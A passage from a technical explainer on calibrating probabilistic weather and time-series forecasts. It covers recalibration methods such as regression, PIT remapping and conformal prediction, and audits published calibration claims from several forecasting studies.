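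In the reliability diagrams, the forecast probability is the fraction of each 33 km square above the threshold, averaged over the ensemble members. Over the full three hours, both models' probabilities were too high at both thresholds. StormScope's curves were closer to the diagonal throughout, especially at 55 dBZ. The 55 dBZ curves stop below a probability of 0.4 because it is rare for most members to predict such a strong echo in the same place. The diagrams therefore cannot show whether high probabilities of the most dangerous storms are calibrated.

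Separate diagrams for each hour show that StormScope was better calibrated than WoFS at both thresholds during the first two hours. In the third hour, both ensembles were underdispersed. Pathak and colleagues present these results as curves, without numerical calibration errors, but they do give figures for skill. The probabilistic version of the fractions skill score, where 1 is perfect, fell as follows:

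| Lead time | StormScope, 40 dBZ | WoFS, 40 dBZ | StormScope, 55 dBZ | WoFS, 55 dBZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| 60 minutes | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 120 minutes | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 180 minutes | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

StormScope's advantage disappears by the third hour, and sooner for stronger echoes. A diagram that pools all three hours mixes StormScope's best forecasts with its worst.

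A curve below the diagonal can mean that the members are too similar (underdispersion) or that they all produce too many strong echoes. Underdispersion alone makes high probabilities too high and low ones too low, and the curve crosses the diagonal near the event's overall frequency. For an event this rare, that crossing is so close to zero that the two faults look almost the same. The occurrence ratio could help separate them, since it would be well below 1 only if the model predicted strong echoes too often.

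The 929 forecasts also come from only about 60 days, which meteorologists had chosen for their potential for severe weather. This choice doesn't create the forecaster's dilemma, because it didn't depend on the outcome. But many of the forecasts cover the same storms, so uncertainty bands for these curves should come from resampling days rather than individual forecasts.

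## Recalibration, and what a coverage guarantee promises

Recalibration adjusts forecast distributions to match past outcomes. A forecaster can refit an ensemble's mean and spread by regression, remap the stated probabilities, or use conformal prediction, which sets interval widths from past errors and comes with a coverage guarantee. The guarantee applies to average coverage over all cases, so intervals can still be too wide in one region and too narrow in another.

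### Three sets of data

Every method here needs three separate sets of data, one to train the model, one to recalibrate it and one to test the result. A model's errors are usually smaller on its training data than on new data. Suppose the RMSE is 1.2 m/s on the training data and 1.5 m/s on new data. If the errors are normal, an interval of ±1.97 m/s around the forecast covers 90% of the training outcomes but only 81% of new ones. Coverage on the recalibration data is also weak evidence of calibration, because the forecaster chose the widths to cover about 90% of those outcomes.

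A forecaster who recalibrates every day can use each outcome first to test a forecast and then to recalibrate. The outcome must enter the recalibration data only after the forecaster has issued the forecast it tests.

### Regression on past ensembles

Nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression corrects the mean and the spread of an ensemble together. It issues a normal distribution with

mean = a + b × ensemble mean

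variance = c + d × S²,

where S² is the ensemble variance and c and d can't be negative. "Nonhomogeneous" means that the variance differs from case to case. The forecaster chooses the four coefficients that minimise the average CRPS over recent forecasts.

Station A's ensemble had a mean of 8 m/s and a spread of 2 m/s. If a = 0.5, b = 0.9, c = 1 and d = 1.25, the corrected mean is 7.7 m/s and the variance is 1 + 1.25 × 4 = 6, so the 90% interval widens from 4.7–11.3 to 3.7–11.7 m/s. On a settled day with a spread of 0.5 m/s, the corrected standard deviation is 1.15 m/s. Because b can be below 1, the regression can also shrink forecasts that vary too much from day to day, which adding spread would make worse.

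Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005) tested the method on two-day forecasts for the Pacific Northwest in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*. The ensemble's five members were based on different analyses of the weather, so they gave each member its own weight. The range of five members should cover two thirds of outcomes. At that level, the corrected intervals covered 65.9% of outcomes for air pressure and 68.6% for temperature. When they fitted the coefficients with the logarithmic score instead of the CRPS, the intervals were wider and covered 68.1% and 72.7%.

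Correcting only the biases of the pressure forecasts made the members more alike and left the ensemble even more underdispersed. The full regression had a 16% lower CRPS than this bias-corrected ensemble. In about 28% of cases, the regression's interval was shorter than the range of the raw members, so it didn't always widen the forecasts.

Gneiting and colleagues also compared training periods of 19 to 62 days. With fewer than 30 days, the intervals were too narrow. Beyond 45 days, the scores slowly got worse, presumably because the model's biases change with the season. They settled on the latest 40 days. Such a short record is enough because the method estimates only a few parameters, but the method relies on the chosen distribution having the right shape. For wind speed, forecasters often use a normal distribution cut off at zero.

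A correction can also fail to carry over to new places. Lakatos applied the regression to two-day wind forecasts in Germany, with a nominal level of 96%. The regional version uses one set of coefficients for all stations. The local version fits each station separately, and for a station without observations it uses the coefficients of the observed station with the most similar forecasts.

| Method | Coverage, observed stations | Mean width (m/s) | Coverage, unobserved stations | Mean width (m/s) |
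|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 59% | 2.4 | 59% | 2.3 |
| Local regression | 94% | 4.5 | 82% | 4.4 |
| Regional regression | 94% | 5.6 | 94% | 5.5 |

Local regression cut the CRPS from 0.99 to 0.63 m/s at observed stations, but its CRPS at unobserved stations was 1.07 m/s, worse than the raw ensemble's 0.97 m/s.

### Remapping PIT values

If the forecasts have the wrong shape, a forecaster with a long record can correct them without assuming a new one. Let G(u) be the share of past PIT values at or below u. The remapped forecast is

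F_new(x) = G(F(x)).

The earlier forecaster states a standard deviation of 1 m/s, but the errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s. About 14% of outcomes fall below the stated 5% quantile, so remapping relabels it as the 14% quantile. The stated 0.7% quantile becomes the new 5% quantile, because 5% of outcomes fall below it. The new 90% interval therefore runs from the stated 0.7% quantile to the stated 99.3% quantile, which gives the correct half-width of 2.47 m/s.

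Remapping also needs many past cases. In this example, only about five of 100 past PIT values would be below 0.007, so the new lower limit would depend on those few. For a 99% interval, fewer than one of the 100 outcomes on average would lie beyond each correct limit, so the forecaster would have to guess that part of the curve or fit a smooth curve. Remapping a raw ensemble also can't assign any probability to values outside the range of its members.

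Remapping uses the same map for every forecast, so it can't correct faults that cancel out in the PIT histogram. The unfocused forecaster's PIT values are already uniform, so remapping would leave its forecasts unchanged even though every one of them is wrong.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction makes no assumption about the shape of the errors. In the split version, the forecaster sets aside calibration cases that played no part in training. With 99 such cases and a 90% level, the procedure is:

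1. Train a point forecasting model on the training data, then leave it fixed.
2. Calculate its absolute error on each of the 99 calibration cases.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. Calculate the rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With α = 0.1 and n = 99, this is 0.9 × 100 = 90.
5. Use the 90th smallest error as the half-width of every new interval. If it is 3.2 m/s and the next forecast is 8 m/s, the interval is 4.8–11.2 m/s.

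The guarantee, as Sen and Saha (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Spatially Dependent Data via Sequential Whitening*, set it out, is

1 − α ≤ P(outcome falls inside the interval) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The lower limit holds if the calibration errors and the new error are exchangeable, and the upper limit also requires that no two errors are equal. Neither limit requires the model to be accurate.

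If the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 errors. The interval covers the outcome if that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of exactly 90%. If the calibration errors come from summer and the new one from a stormy winter, the new error is more likely to have a high rank, and the argument fails. The errors don't have to be independent. If the calibration sites and the new site are all chosen at random from the same region, their errors can be correlated and still exchangeable.

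For 90% intervals, the method needs at least nine calibration errors. With eight, it would have to use the ninth smallest error, which doesn't exist, so only an infinitely wide interval meets the guarantee.

The probability in the guarantee also averages over the calibration sets the forecaster might have drawn. A single set fixes the half-width, which may then be too small or too large for all later forecasts. With 99 independent errors, the intervals' long-run coverage has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and lies between about 83% and 95% for 95% of calibration sets. With 999 errors, the standard deviation is 1 point. Correlated errors increase this variation, which the 1/n term in the earlier block test allows for.

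Consecutive errors in a time series are usually not exchangeable, but the method can still work approximately. Zhai and colleagues prove that the coverage probability approaches the nominal level as the calibration set grows, if the series behaves the same way throughout and the dependence between its values fades quickly enough with time. In one of their simulations, 90% intervals had 88.8% coverage with 32 calibration cases and 90.2% with 4,096.

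### Marginal and conditional coverage

The conformal guarantee concerns marginal coverage. Suppose two regions are equally common among the forecasts, and their errors are normal with standard deviations of 1 and 3 m/s. With a large calibration set drawn from both, the method arrives at a half-width of about 3.85 m/s:

| Region | Coverage with shared half-width of 3.85 m/s | Half-width for 90% coverage in that region (m/s) |
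|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 1 m/s | 99.99% | 1.64 |
| Standard deviation 3 m/s | 80% | 4.93 |
| Average | 90% | 3.29 |

The coverage guarantee holds, but outcomes in the second region fall outside their intervals twice as often as stated. Using a separate half-width for each region would correct this and make the intervals 15% narrower on average.

The forecaster can run the procedure separately in each region. The guarantee then applies within each region, if the errors there are exchangeable. The forecaster can also divide each error by the standard deviation stated for that case, find the cutoff for these ratios, and multiply it by the standard deviation stated for the new forecast. This keeps the marginal guarantee, and it improves conditional coverage if the stated standard deviations are roughly proportional to the true ones.

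Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee correct coverage for every exact combination of place, season and weather, however finely the forecaster divides the cases. Suppose the forecast depends on air pressure, which can take any value in a range. A calibration set contains no case with exactly today's pressure, so the forecaster has to learn from cases with similar pressures.

Now suppose that outcomes vary enormously when the pressure is within a tiny range around today's value, which happens with probability one in a million. A calibration set of 99 cases would include no pressures in that range 99.99% of the time, so it would look the same as if nothing unusual happened there. A method that guaranteed 90% coverage in both situations would therefore need enormous intervals even when nothing was unusual. Since the unusual outcomes could be spread arbitrarily widely, and the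 tiny range could be around any pressure, the intervals would have to be infinitely wide at least 90% of the time at almost every pressure.

The argument doesn't apply to a few large groups that each have their own calibration cases. It also doesn't apply if the forecaster assumes that errors change smoothly with pressure or follow a known type of distribution, but then the guarantee depends on that assumption.

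### Calibration by cluster

Kim and colleagues divide a map into clusters and calibrate each one separately. Their neural network predicts quantiles at places without measurements. During training, it also learns a set of central points, and each place belongs to the cluster of its nearest centre. For a 90% interval, the calibration then works as follows:

1. For each calibration case, find how far the outcome lies outside the interval between the 5% and 95% quantiles. If it is inside, the distance is zero.
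2. In each cluster, find the distance that 90% of cases don't exceed.
3. Extend both ends of every interval in the cluster by that distance.
4. If a cluster has too few calibration cases, use the distance calculated from the whole map.

The distances can't be negative, so this version can widen intervals but can't narrow them. The last step keeps the intervals finite, but small clusters then have only the guarantee for the whole map. Even in larger clusters, the guarantee holds only if calibration and test errors are exchangeable within the cluster.

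Kim and colleagues tested the method on simulated data for 10,000 places at 100 times. They used 10% of the places for training and calibration and the rest for testing. They either spread the observed places evenly or concentrated them near one corner. The comparison method used an older network with fixed centres and one adjustment for the whole map.

| Observed places | Coverage, one adjustment | Coverage, by cluster | Worst tenth of places, one adjustment | Worst tenth of places, by cluster |
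|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, even | 92.4% | 93.1% | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| Fixed, concentrated | 86.9% | 92.1% | 63.5% | 73.9% |
| Changing, even | 90.9% | 91.5% | 83.7% | 84.7% |
| Changing, concentrated | 80.9% | 90.7% | 62.4% | 81.0% |

The gains with concentrated sampling are large, but the network changed along with the calibration, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the clusters. The figures for the worst tenth of places also make calibration look worse than it is, because with 100 independent outcomes at each place, chance alone would bring coverage in the worst tenth of perfectly calibrated places down to about 85%.

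On real fine-particle pollution data, the method raised coverage in all three regions when the observed locations changed and were concentrated: from 83% to 86% around the Banda Sea, from 76% to 80% in the United States and from 79% to 83% in China. Coverage still fell short of 90% in every region, and uneven sampling can't be the only cause, because coverage in the United States was 79% with fixed, evenly spread locations. One possible cause is that the team calibrated on the validation data, which developers usually also use to decide when to stop training.

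### Whitening correlated errors

Sen and Saha also predict values at places without measurements, but they use the correlation between errors at nearby sites. If a model's predictions are too low at several monitors around a town, they are probably too low in the town as well. Kriging, the standard method in spatial statistics, predicts the error at a new site as a weighted combination of known errors, with weights that depend on how correlation falls with distance.

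An earlier conformal method kriged only from the errors at training sites. Sen and Saha also use the errors at calibration sites, which may be closer to the target. They put the calibration sites in an order and predict the error at each one from the errors at the training sites and at the calibration sites before it. This keeps each error out of its own prediction, which would otherwise be perfect and leave nothing to calibrate with. They then subtract the prediction from the error and divide by the prediction's standard deviation. This is called whitening because, if the correlations are right, the resulting scores are uncorrelated and have the same variance.

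Suppose errors at two sites have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. If the first error is 1.5, the prediction for the second is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. If the second error is actually 0.1, its score is (0.1 − 0.9)/0.8 = −1. The target site comes last in the order. Its interval is centred on the model's forecast plus the predicted error. The half-width is the standard deviation of that prediction times the conformal cutoff for the absolute scores.

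Coverage is at least the nominal level for any arrangement of sites if the assumed covariances are correct and the errors jointly follow an elliptical distribution, a family that includes the multivariate normal. The method relies on these assumptions instead of exchangeability of the raw errors, although in practice the covariances are estimated.

Sen and Saha simulated 500 data sets for each of several arrangements, usually with 330 training sites, 166 calibration sites and five targets. Each cell of the table has the coverage of nominal 90% intervals, then their mean width:

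| Arrangement | Ordinary split conformal | Kriging from training sites | Whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sites, strong correlation | 91%, 2.59 | 91%, 1.84 | 92%, 1.76 |
| Monitors in clusters | 91%, 3.23 | 90%, 3.06 | 92%, 2.16 |
| Calibration sites in a distant patch | 91%, 3.34 | 85%, 1.90 | 91%, 1.86 |
| Targets in a block without data | 85%, 3.05 | 87%, 2.74 | 87%, 2.64 |
| Correlation range differs between halves | 87%, 3.39 | 88%, 2.39 | 88%, 2.29 |

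Whitening gave the narrowest intervals in every row, but it didn't restore coverage in the last two. In the block without data, the assumed type of covariance was right, but errors in estimating it had more effect on targets with no close neighbours. In the last row, a method that gives more weight to calibration sites near the target did better, with 90% coverage. But it produced infinitely wide intervals for a quarter of the targets when the calibration sites were in a distant patch.

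Sen and Saha then used 2022 annual averages of fine-particle pollution from 723 US monitors. When they held out monitors at random, whitened intervals covered 89.8% of outcomes and were 18% narrower than ordinary conformal ones. Coverage, averaged over 49 regions, fell to 87.9% when they held out whole states.

That average hid much larger differences between regions. In 19 regions with at least 16 monitors, they used half of the monitors to estimate κ, the size of the region's standardised errors relative to those used for calibration. The predicted coverage is 2Φ(1.645/κ) − 1, which is the earlier coverage formula with 1/κ in place of s/σ. In the six regions with the highest κ, predicted coverage averaged 77%, and coverage on the other half of the monitors was 74%. In the seven with the lowest κ, the figures were 99% and 98%. The prediction is a useful warning, but it requires measurements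 from the region, so it can't be made where there are no monitors.

### Updating through time

Forecasters can also keep adjusting the width as outcomes arrive. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès developed conformal methods of this kind, which don't require exchangeability. In a simple version, the half-width q changes after every forecast:

q(t + 1) = q(t) + η(m(t) − α),

where m(t) is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and η is a step size. With η = 0.5 m/s and α = 0.1, the half-width grows by 0.45 m/s after a miss and shrinks by 0.05 m/s after a hit. Nine hits therefore offset one miss.

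Adding up the changes over T forecasts gives

average miss rate − α = (q(T + 1) − q(1)) / (ηT).

If no error is larger than B, the half-width can't grow far beyond B, because there are no misses once it exceeds B. It also can't fall far below zero, because every outcome is a miss there. The miss rate is therefore within (B + η)/(ηT) of α. If B is 15 m/s, this bound is 8.5 percentage points after a year of daily forecasts and 0.85 points after ten years, however the weather changes.

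This guarantee applies to average coverage over time, not to coverage on any particular day. Coverage of 100% for nine months and 60% for three months averages 90%. A forecaster can also average 90% by issuing an infinitely wide interval on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth.

The updates also react only after the intervals have failed. If the standard deviation of the errors doubles from 2 to 4 m/s, the correct half-width rises from 3.3 to 6.6 m/s, and the forecaster needs at least eight misses to reach it. A larger step would react faster but make the widths fluctuate more in quiet periods. The delay is longer for forecasts made many days ahead.

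### What recalibration leaves alone

Recalibration can't supply information that the forecasts lack. The coverage guarantee of split conformal prediction holds even if a forecaster predicts the annual average wind every day, but the intervals will be wide and have the same width every day. Remapping doesn't improve the climatological forecaster's forecasts either, because they are already calibrated overall.

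Correcting each place separately also does not correct the dependence between places. Feldmann, Scheuerer and Thorarinsdottir, in *Spatial Postprocessing of Ensemble Forecasts for Temperature Using Nonhomogeneous Gaussian Regression*, corrected 21-hour forecasts from a 20-member ensemble at 514 German stations. The correction raised the coverage of nominal 90.5% prediction intervals from 26% to 88% and lowered the CRPS from 1.56 to 1.04 °C. A version that also used each station's recent climate lowered the CRPS to 0.96 °C, but its coverage was slightly lower, at 86.6%.

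When Feldmann and colleagues combined the corrected station forecasts as if their errors were independent, the rank histograms for whole maps showed poor calibration. The combined forecasts also exaggerated temperature differences between stations less than 50 km apart. Ensemble copula coupling, which restores the ordering of the raw ensemble members, made those differences too small. Adding random errors whose correlation falls with distance worked best on average, but the correlations were too weak on the northern plain and too strong near the Alps.

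A correction learned from past errors can make forecasts worse when conditions change. Suppose a forecaster subtracts 1 m/s from every forecast because the old model was too high by 1 m/s on average. If a new model has no bias and its errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s, the correction makes its forecasts 1 m/s too low on average. Even with the right width, the 90% intervals then cover only 83% of outcomes until the forecaster refits the correction.

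## Judging a published claim of well-calibrated uncertainty

Many papers describe a model's uncertainty as "calibrated" or "reliable". Most readers don't have the forecasts and outcomes they would need to rerun the tests, but they can check the claim against the evidence in the paper.

### A procedure for reviewers

A reviewer can start by finding the claim and the result that supports it, then look up that kind of result in the table below. The table applies to results that come from data not used for training or recalibration and are clear enough to rule out chance.

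| Evidence | Strongest sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| Lower RMSE or MAE | The new model's point forecasts were closer to the outcomes. |
| Lower CRPS | The new model's distributions were better overall, by this score. |
| Overall coverage close to nominal | Averaged over all test cases, the intervals at this level contained about the stated share of outcomes. |
| Spread–error ratio close to 1 | Averaged over all test cases, the ensemble's spread was about as large as the error of its mean. |
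| Coverage close to nominal in subgroups chosen beforehand | The intervals at this level were about right in each of these regions, seasons or situations. |
| Joint checks on totals, maxima or durations | The forecasts were calibrated for the totals, maxima or durations tested. |

If the paper's claim is stronger than the sentence in the table, the reviewer can ask for the missing test or a weaker claim. More evidence of the same kind, such as a lower CRPS on ten datasets, doesn't support the stronger claim. The missing test usually takes little extra work, since anyone who has calculated a CRPS already has the forecast distributions needed to calculate coverage.

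The reviewer should also look for the average interval width and the number of separate dates. The number of dates matters because even a million forecasts from one week are weak evidence about calibration in any other week.

### An audit of the Stateline wind study

The Stateline comparison of 2007 is a good test of this procedure because it reports far more than most papers do. Gneiting and colleagues reported the following results for each method's 5,136 two-hour forecasts from May to November 2003:

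| Measure | Persistence | Autoregressive | RST |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE (m/s) | 1.61 | 1.53 | 1.34 |
| CRPS (m/s) | 1.20 | 1.12 | 0.97 |
| Coverage of 50% intervals | 50.9% | 55.6% | 51.2% |
| Mean width of 50% intervals (m/s) | 2.63 | 2.74 | 2.20 |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 89.2% | 90.4% | 88.4% |
| Mean width of 90% intervals (m/s) | 7.51 | 6.55 | 5.31 |
| PIT histogram | roughly flat | humped | roughly flat |

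The reviewer needs a standard error to judge the coverage figures. If the hours were independent, the standard error would be 0.7 percentage points for the 50% intervals and 0.4 points for the 90% intervals. When ideal forecasts are made two hours ahead, whether an interval contains the observed value can be correlated only between neighbouring hours, which can at most double the variance of the coverage figure. The standard errors for an ideal forecaster are therefore at most 1.0 and 0.6 points.

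Moving from persistence to the autoregressive method lowered the MAE by 5% and the CRPS by 7%. Coverage of the 90% intervals moved from 0.8 percentage points below nominal to 0.4 above. Both coverage figures are within chance variation of the nominal level, so they show no gain in calibration, although a paper with only these three results could have claimed better calibration along with better accuracy and a better score.

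The other results show that calibration got worse. Coverage of the 50% intervals rose to 5.6 points above nominal, more than five standard errors, and the PIT histogram became humped. The errors had shrunk on average, while the 50% intervals had widened by 4%.

One would expect overly wide 50% intervals and correct 90% intervals from a forecaster who misses changes in predictability. In an earlier example, a forecaster states the same standard deviation on settled and unsettled days, and the 90% intervals cover 89% of outcomes while the 50% intervals cover 61%. Gneiting and colleagues similarly explain that the autoregressive method estimates its variance from the latest 40 days, so it can't follow rapid changes in how predictable the wind is. Its PIT values were also correlated at lags of up to five hours, not just one hour.

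The autoregressive method's lower CRPS is still an advantage. It had the lower CRPS in all seven months of the paper's table, including November, when its MAE was slightly higher than that of persistence (1.54 vs. 1.51 m/s). The comparison therefore supports a claim that its forecasts are better overall, but not that they are better calibrated.

Moving from the autoregressive method to RST cut the MAE by another 12% and the CRPS by 13%. RST had the lower CRPS in every month. If the two methods were equally good and the months independent, this would happen by chance once in 128 times. RST also had the lowest Brier score at every wind-speed threshold, so its advantage was not limited to one part of the range.

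Calibration improved too, at least in the middle of the distribution. Coverage of the 50% intervals was within about one standard error of nominal, the PIT histogram looked flat, and the correlations between PIT values were compatible with ideal forecasts. However, the 90% intervals missed 11.6% of outcomes instead of 10%, a difference of 2.7 standard errors even with the larger standard error that allows for correlation. Either the intervals were slightly too narrow or the misses clustered more than they should have.

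The coverage shortfall is too small to explain RST's narrower intervals. If the errors are roughly normal near the ends of the intervals, widening the 90% intervals by 5% would raise coverage to 90%. Their average width would then be 5.6 m/s, still 15% narrower than the autoregressive intervals. Comparing widths at equal coverage avoids giving a model credit for intervals that are too narrow to reach their stated coverage.

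Gneiting and colleagues conclude that RST was both the best calibrated and the sharpest method. The evidence for sharpness is very strong. RST was clearly better calibrated than the autoregressive method in the middle of the distribution, but persistence had coverage closer to nominal at both levels. The case for ranking RST above persistence on calibration depends mainly on the correlations between PIT values, which extended beyond neighbouring hours for persistence.

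The paper also reports that all three methods' average forecast distributions differed from the distribution of outcomes at low wind speeds, most of all for the autoregressive method. Winds below 1 m/s almost never occurred, although the forecasts gave some probability to a wind of exactly zero. Gneiting and colleagues suggested a different distribution for RST, and this change later gave small but consistent improvements.

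The study reported scores by month, but not coverage by month, time of day or wind regime. Its data also come from one site and include no winter months. So it can't show that RST's intervals were right in each situation, or how well the method would predict the total output of several wind farms.

### Different winners in the 2026 survey

In September 2026, Besher and colleagues added an experiment to their survey of forecasting methods. One of its three datasets contains daily COVID-19 cases in 11 Belgian provinces. Each model predicted the last 30 days of the record from a single starting date, which gives 330 outcomes. The paper plots 95% intervals, so 95% is presumably also the nominal level for the coverage figures. The paper calls the interval score the Winkler score. These are eight of the 16 models:

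| Model | Source of its uncertainty | MAE (cases) | CRPS (cases) | Coverage | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCEN | Random noise in a graph network | 55.2 | 42.2 | 86.1% | 563 |
| Chronos-2 | Quantiles from a pretrained model | 61.4 | 44.3 | 98.2% | 447 |
| DeepAR | Parameters of a chosen distribution | 65.0 | 48.3 | 82.4% | 489 |
| TimeGrad | Diffusion model | 71.5 | 54.6 | 56.4% | 762 |
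| LSTM-PC | Size of past errors | 97.0 | 71.9 | 99.4% | 677 |
| LSTM-BE | Ensemble from resampling | 97.0 | 67.2 | 97.6% | 693 |
| K2VAE | Variational autoencoder | 98.2 | 80.2 | 93.6% | 983 |
| GpGp | Gaussian process | 118.5 | 499.1 | 100% | 7,381 |

GCEN had the lowest MAE and CRPS of all 16 models, but it ranked tenth for how close its coverage was to 95%. K2VAE ranked first on coverage and eleventh on both MAE and CRPS. Chronos-2 had the best interval score, even though its intervals covered more than 95% of outcomes. A paper that reported only one of these metrics could have recommended any of the three models, depending on the metric.

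The models in the two LSTM rows use the same type of neural network and have identical point errors. They differ only in how they generate uncertainty, so a user can't choose between them by MAE. The resampled ensemble has the better CRPS, but the method based on past errors has a slightly better interval score, so even proper scores can rank two equally accurate models differently.

The conflict is even sharper on another dataset, of monthly airline passengers, where K2VAE had the lowest MAE (18.0) but one of the highest CRPS values (46.2). The CRPS of a point forecast is its absolute error, so a user would have scored better by discarding K2VAE's distribution and treating its point forecast as certain. Whenever a paper reports both measures, reviewers can check whether the CRPS is above the MAE, which means that the stated distribution scores worse than the point forecast alone.

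Accuracy and calibration do not always conflict. On hourly traffic data from 963 sensors, the MVEN model had the lowest scaled absolute error and the coverage closest to 95%, at 94.8%. A different model, which predicts quantiles directly, had the best CRPS and interval score.

The coverage figures are limited evidence about each model in general, because the 330 Belgian outcomes come from one phase of the epidemic. If the correlations were 0.2 between provinces and 0.5 between consecutive days, as in the earlier example with 50 wind stations, the effective sample size would be about 37 and the standard error 3.6 points. Chance could then easily explain the difference between K2VAE and Chronos-2, but GCEN's shortfall of 9 points would still be hard to attribute to chance. However, forecasts up to 30 days ahead from a single start date can have errors in the same direction for the whole month.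 The test would then have little more than one independent case, and no statistical correction could replace forecasts from other start dates.

The airline test is even smaller, with only 12 months. Besher and colleagues describe the best-scoring model's coverage of 91.7% (11 of 12) as close to nominal. But even if the months were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true coverage would run from 62% to nearly 100%.

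Besher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They call the comparison illustrative, state that they ran each model once, from one start date, and warn that a model can achieve high coverage with uselessly wide intervals. Two conformal methods did this on the Belgian data, covering every outcome but with interval scores about six times Chronos-2's. Besher and colleagues explain that the errors used to calibrate these methods, taken from the preceding 90 days, may not have represented the test period.

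The survey also plots coverage separately for each province, which many papers omit, and checks whether a few places determine the average score. GCEN had the lowest average CRPS, but Chronos-2 ranked best across provinces. The result tables contain no joint score, so they can't show whether any model's forecast for the whole of Belgium is calibrated.

### The average behind Sonny-ENS

*Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, November 2026) states more directly that "the ensemble is calibrated." Its weather model trains in less than three days on a single older data-centre graphics processor. The model runs three neural networks 17 times each, with different dropout each time, to produce a 51-member ensemble forecast up to 15 days ahead. For 2022, its CRPS was lower than the ECMWF ensemble's for 96% of the 570 combinations of variable and lead time tested.

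The evidence for calibration is the spread–error ratio, which averaged 0.99 in both test years, 2020 and 2022, over seven main variables and lead times of one to ten days. Cheon corrects the ratio for ensemble size and plots it separately for several variables. For five variables above the surface, the average ratio stayed between 0.987 and 0.996 at every lead time, closer to 1 than for any other ensemble in the comparison. If the ratio were 0.99 everywhere and errors were normally distributed, 90% intervals would cover 89.7% of outcomes.

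But each ratio pools squared errors and variances over the whole globe and about 700 start dates. Places with large errors therefore dominate it. Suppose that errors have a standard deviation of 1 unit within 20 degrees of the equator, which is 34% of the Earth's surface, and 4 units elsewhere. Suppose also that the spread is exactly right outside the tropics and half as large as it should be within them:

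- Average squared error = 0.34 × 1 + 0.66 × 16 = 10.9
- Average ensemble variance = 0.34 × 0.25 + 0.66 × 16 = 10.6
- Spread–error ratio = √(10.6/10.9) = 0.99

With normal errors, the 90% intervals in the tropics would cover only 59% of outcomes, and coverage over the whole globe would be 79%. These numbers are invented, and nothing in the paper suggests that Sonny-ENS has this fault, but a global ratio of 0.99 doesn't rule it out. Even if the ratio were correct in every region, the intervals could be too narrow on some days and too wide on others.

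Cheon finds that dropout adds most of its variation in the tropics, but that the spread then grows fastest along the mid-latitude storm tracks, where small disturbances in the real atmosphere also grow quickly. The map of spread growth correlates at 0.91 with a standard measure of atmospheric instability. This is good evidence that the spread has a physically sensible pattern, but it doesn't show that the spread is the right size in each place, because the analysis compares spread with instability, not with forecast error.

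Other results in the paper bear on calibration indirectly. For temperature and humidity, the members' variation at each spatial scale was within 2.5% of the variation in ERA5, the model's training data. For some other variables, the variation was 31% too high at the smallest scales by day ten. Forecast probabilities of unusually high and low values beat the climatological frequency up to nine days ahead, which shows skill but doesn't separate calibration from discrimination. In a case study of the July 2022 heatwave in England, the observed regional temperature fell between the ensemble's 5% and 95% quantiles in all forecasts made up to eight days ahead, but together these forecasts are only one check because they cover the same event.

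The starting data also matter. Sonny-ENS started from ERA5, which isn't available in time for real forecasts. When Cheon started a smaller version of the model from ECMWF's operational analysis instead, its CRPS rose by 9–14% one day ahead, though the increase almost disappeared by day ten. If errors are normal and the spread stayed the same, the day-one increase implies a spread–error ratio of about 0.9 and 90% intervals that cover about 86% of outcomes.

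The results support a narrower claim, that the spread of forecasts started from ERA5 was within about 1% of the error of their mean when both were averaged over the globe and the test year. Cheon reports no rank histograms, reliability diagrams or general coverage figures. Since the 51 members already exist for every date and grid cell, ranking each outcome among them, with results grouped by region, season and forecast spread, would test the stronger claim that the uncertainty is well calibrated.

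### A lower energy score read as better calibration

*When to Trust Memory* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents REMIND, a neural model for forecasting when conditions differ from those in the training data. It looks for similar past situations and relies on them less when the match is poor or when their outcomes varied widely. The paper describes lower energy scores as a sign of "more accurate and well-calibrated probabilistic forecasts".

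REMIND had the lowest energy score of nine probabilistic models on all three datasets (river flow, traffic and wind speed). The energy score is proper, so this result supports a claim of better forecasts overall. But if a model's errors and its stated uncertainty both shrank by 10%, its energy score would also fall by 10%, with no change in calibration.

On the traffic data, REMIND had a 4% lower energy score than the next-best model, STGNF, along with a 10% lower MAE and a 12% lower RMSE. Better point accuracy alone could explain the whole improvement in the energy score. These figures don't show that calibration got worse either, because the three measures weight large errors differently.

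A stronger piece of evidence comes from an experiment in which Lv and colleagues removed one component at a time. REMIND issues a mixture of normal distributions for each outcome. On the wind data, removing this mixture had the following effect:

| Version | MAE (m/s) | CRPS (normalised) | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the mixture | 1.74 | 0.117 | 19.57 |
| With the mixture | 1.72 | 0.103 | 16.92 |

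The mixture lowered the energy score by 14% but the MAE by only 1%, so most of the gain must come from the distributions around the point forecasts. Lv and colleagues conclude from similar results on river flow that the mixture improves calibration. This is plausible, but the mixture could also have improved discrimination. Decomposing the score or measuring coverage for both versions would help separate the two explanations.

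The energy score is an especially weak basis for claims about whole maps. REMIND forecasts a distribution for each place and time, then treats the outcomes as independent given those distributions. In the earlier example of a region with 100 correlated cells, assuming independence barely changed the energy score but made the interval for the total far too narrow. Suppose that REMIND's distribution were perfect at each of the 581 traffic sensors, and that the errors were normal with equal variances and an average correlation of 0.05. Its 90% interval for total traffic would then cover about 24% of outcomes.

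Lv and colleagues average their results over three training runs and compare errors and the CRPS across cases grouped by how much they differ from the training data. These groups would also suit coverage tests. REMIND outputs full distributions, so its PIT values could be computed without further modelling. The paper reports neither PIT values nor coverage, so its claim about calibration goes further than its evidence.

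### Two model statements

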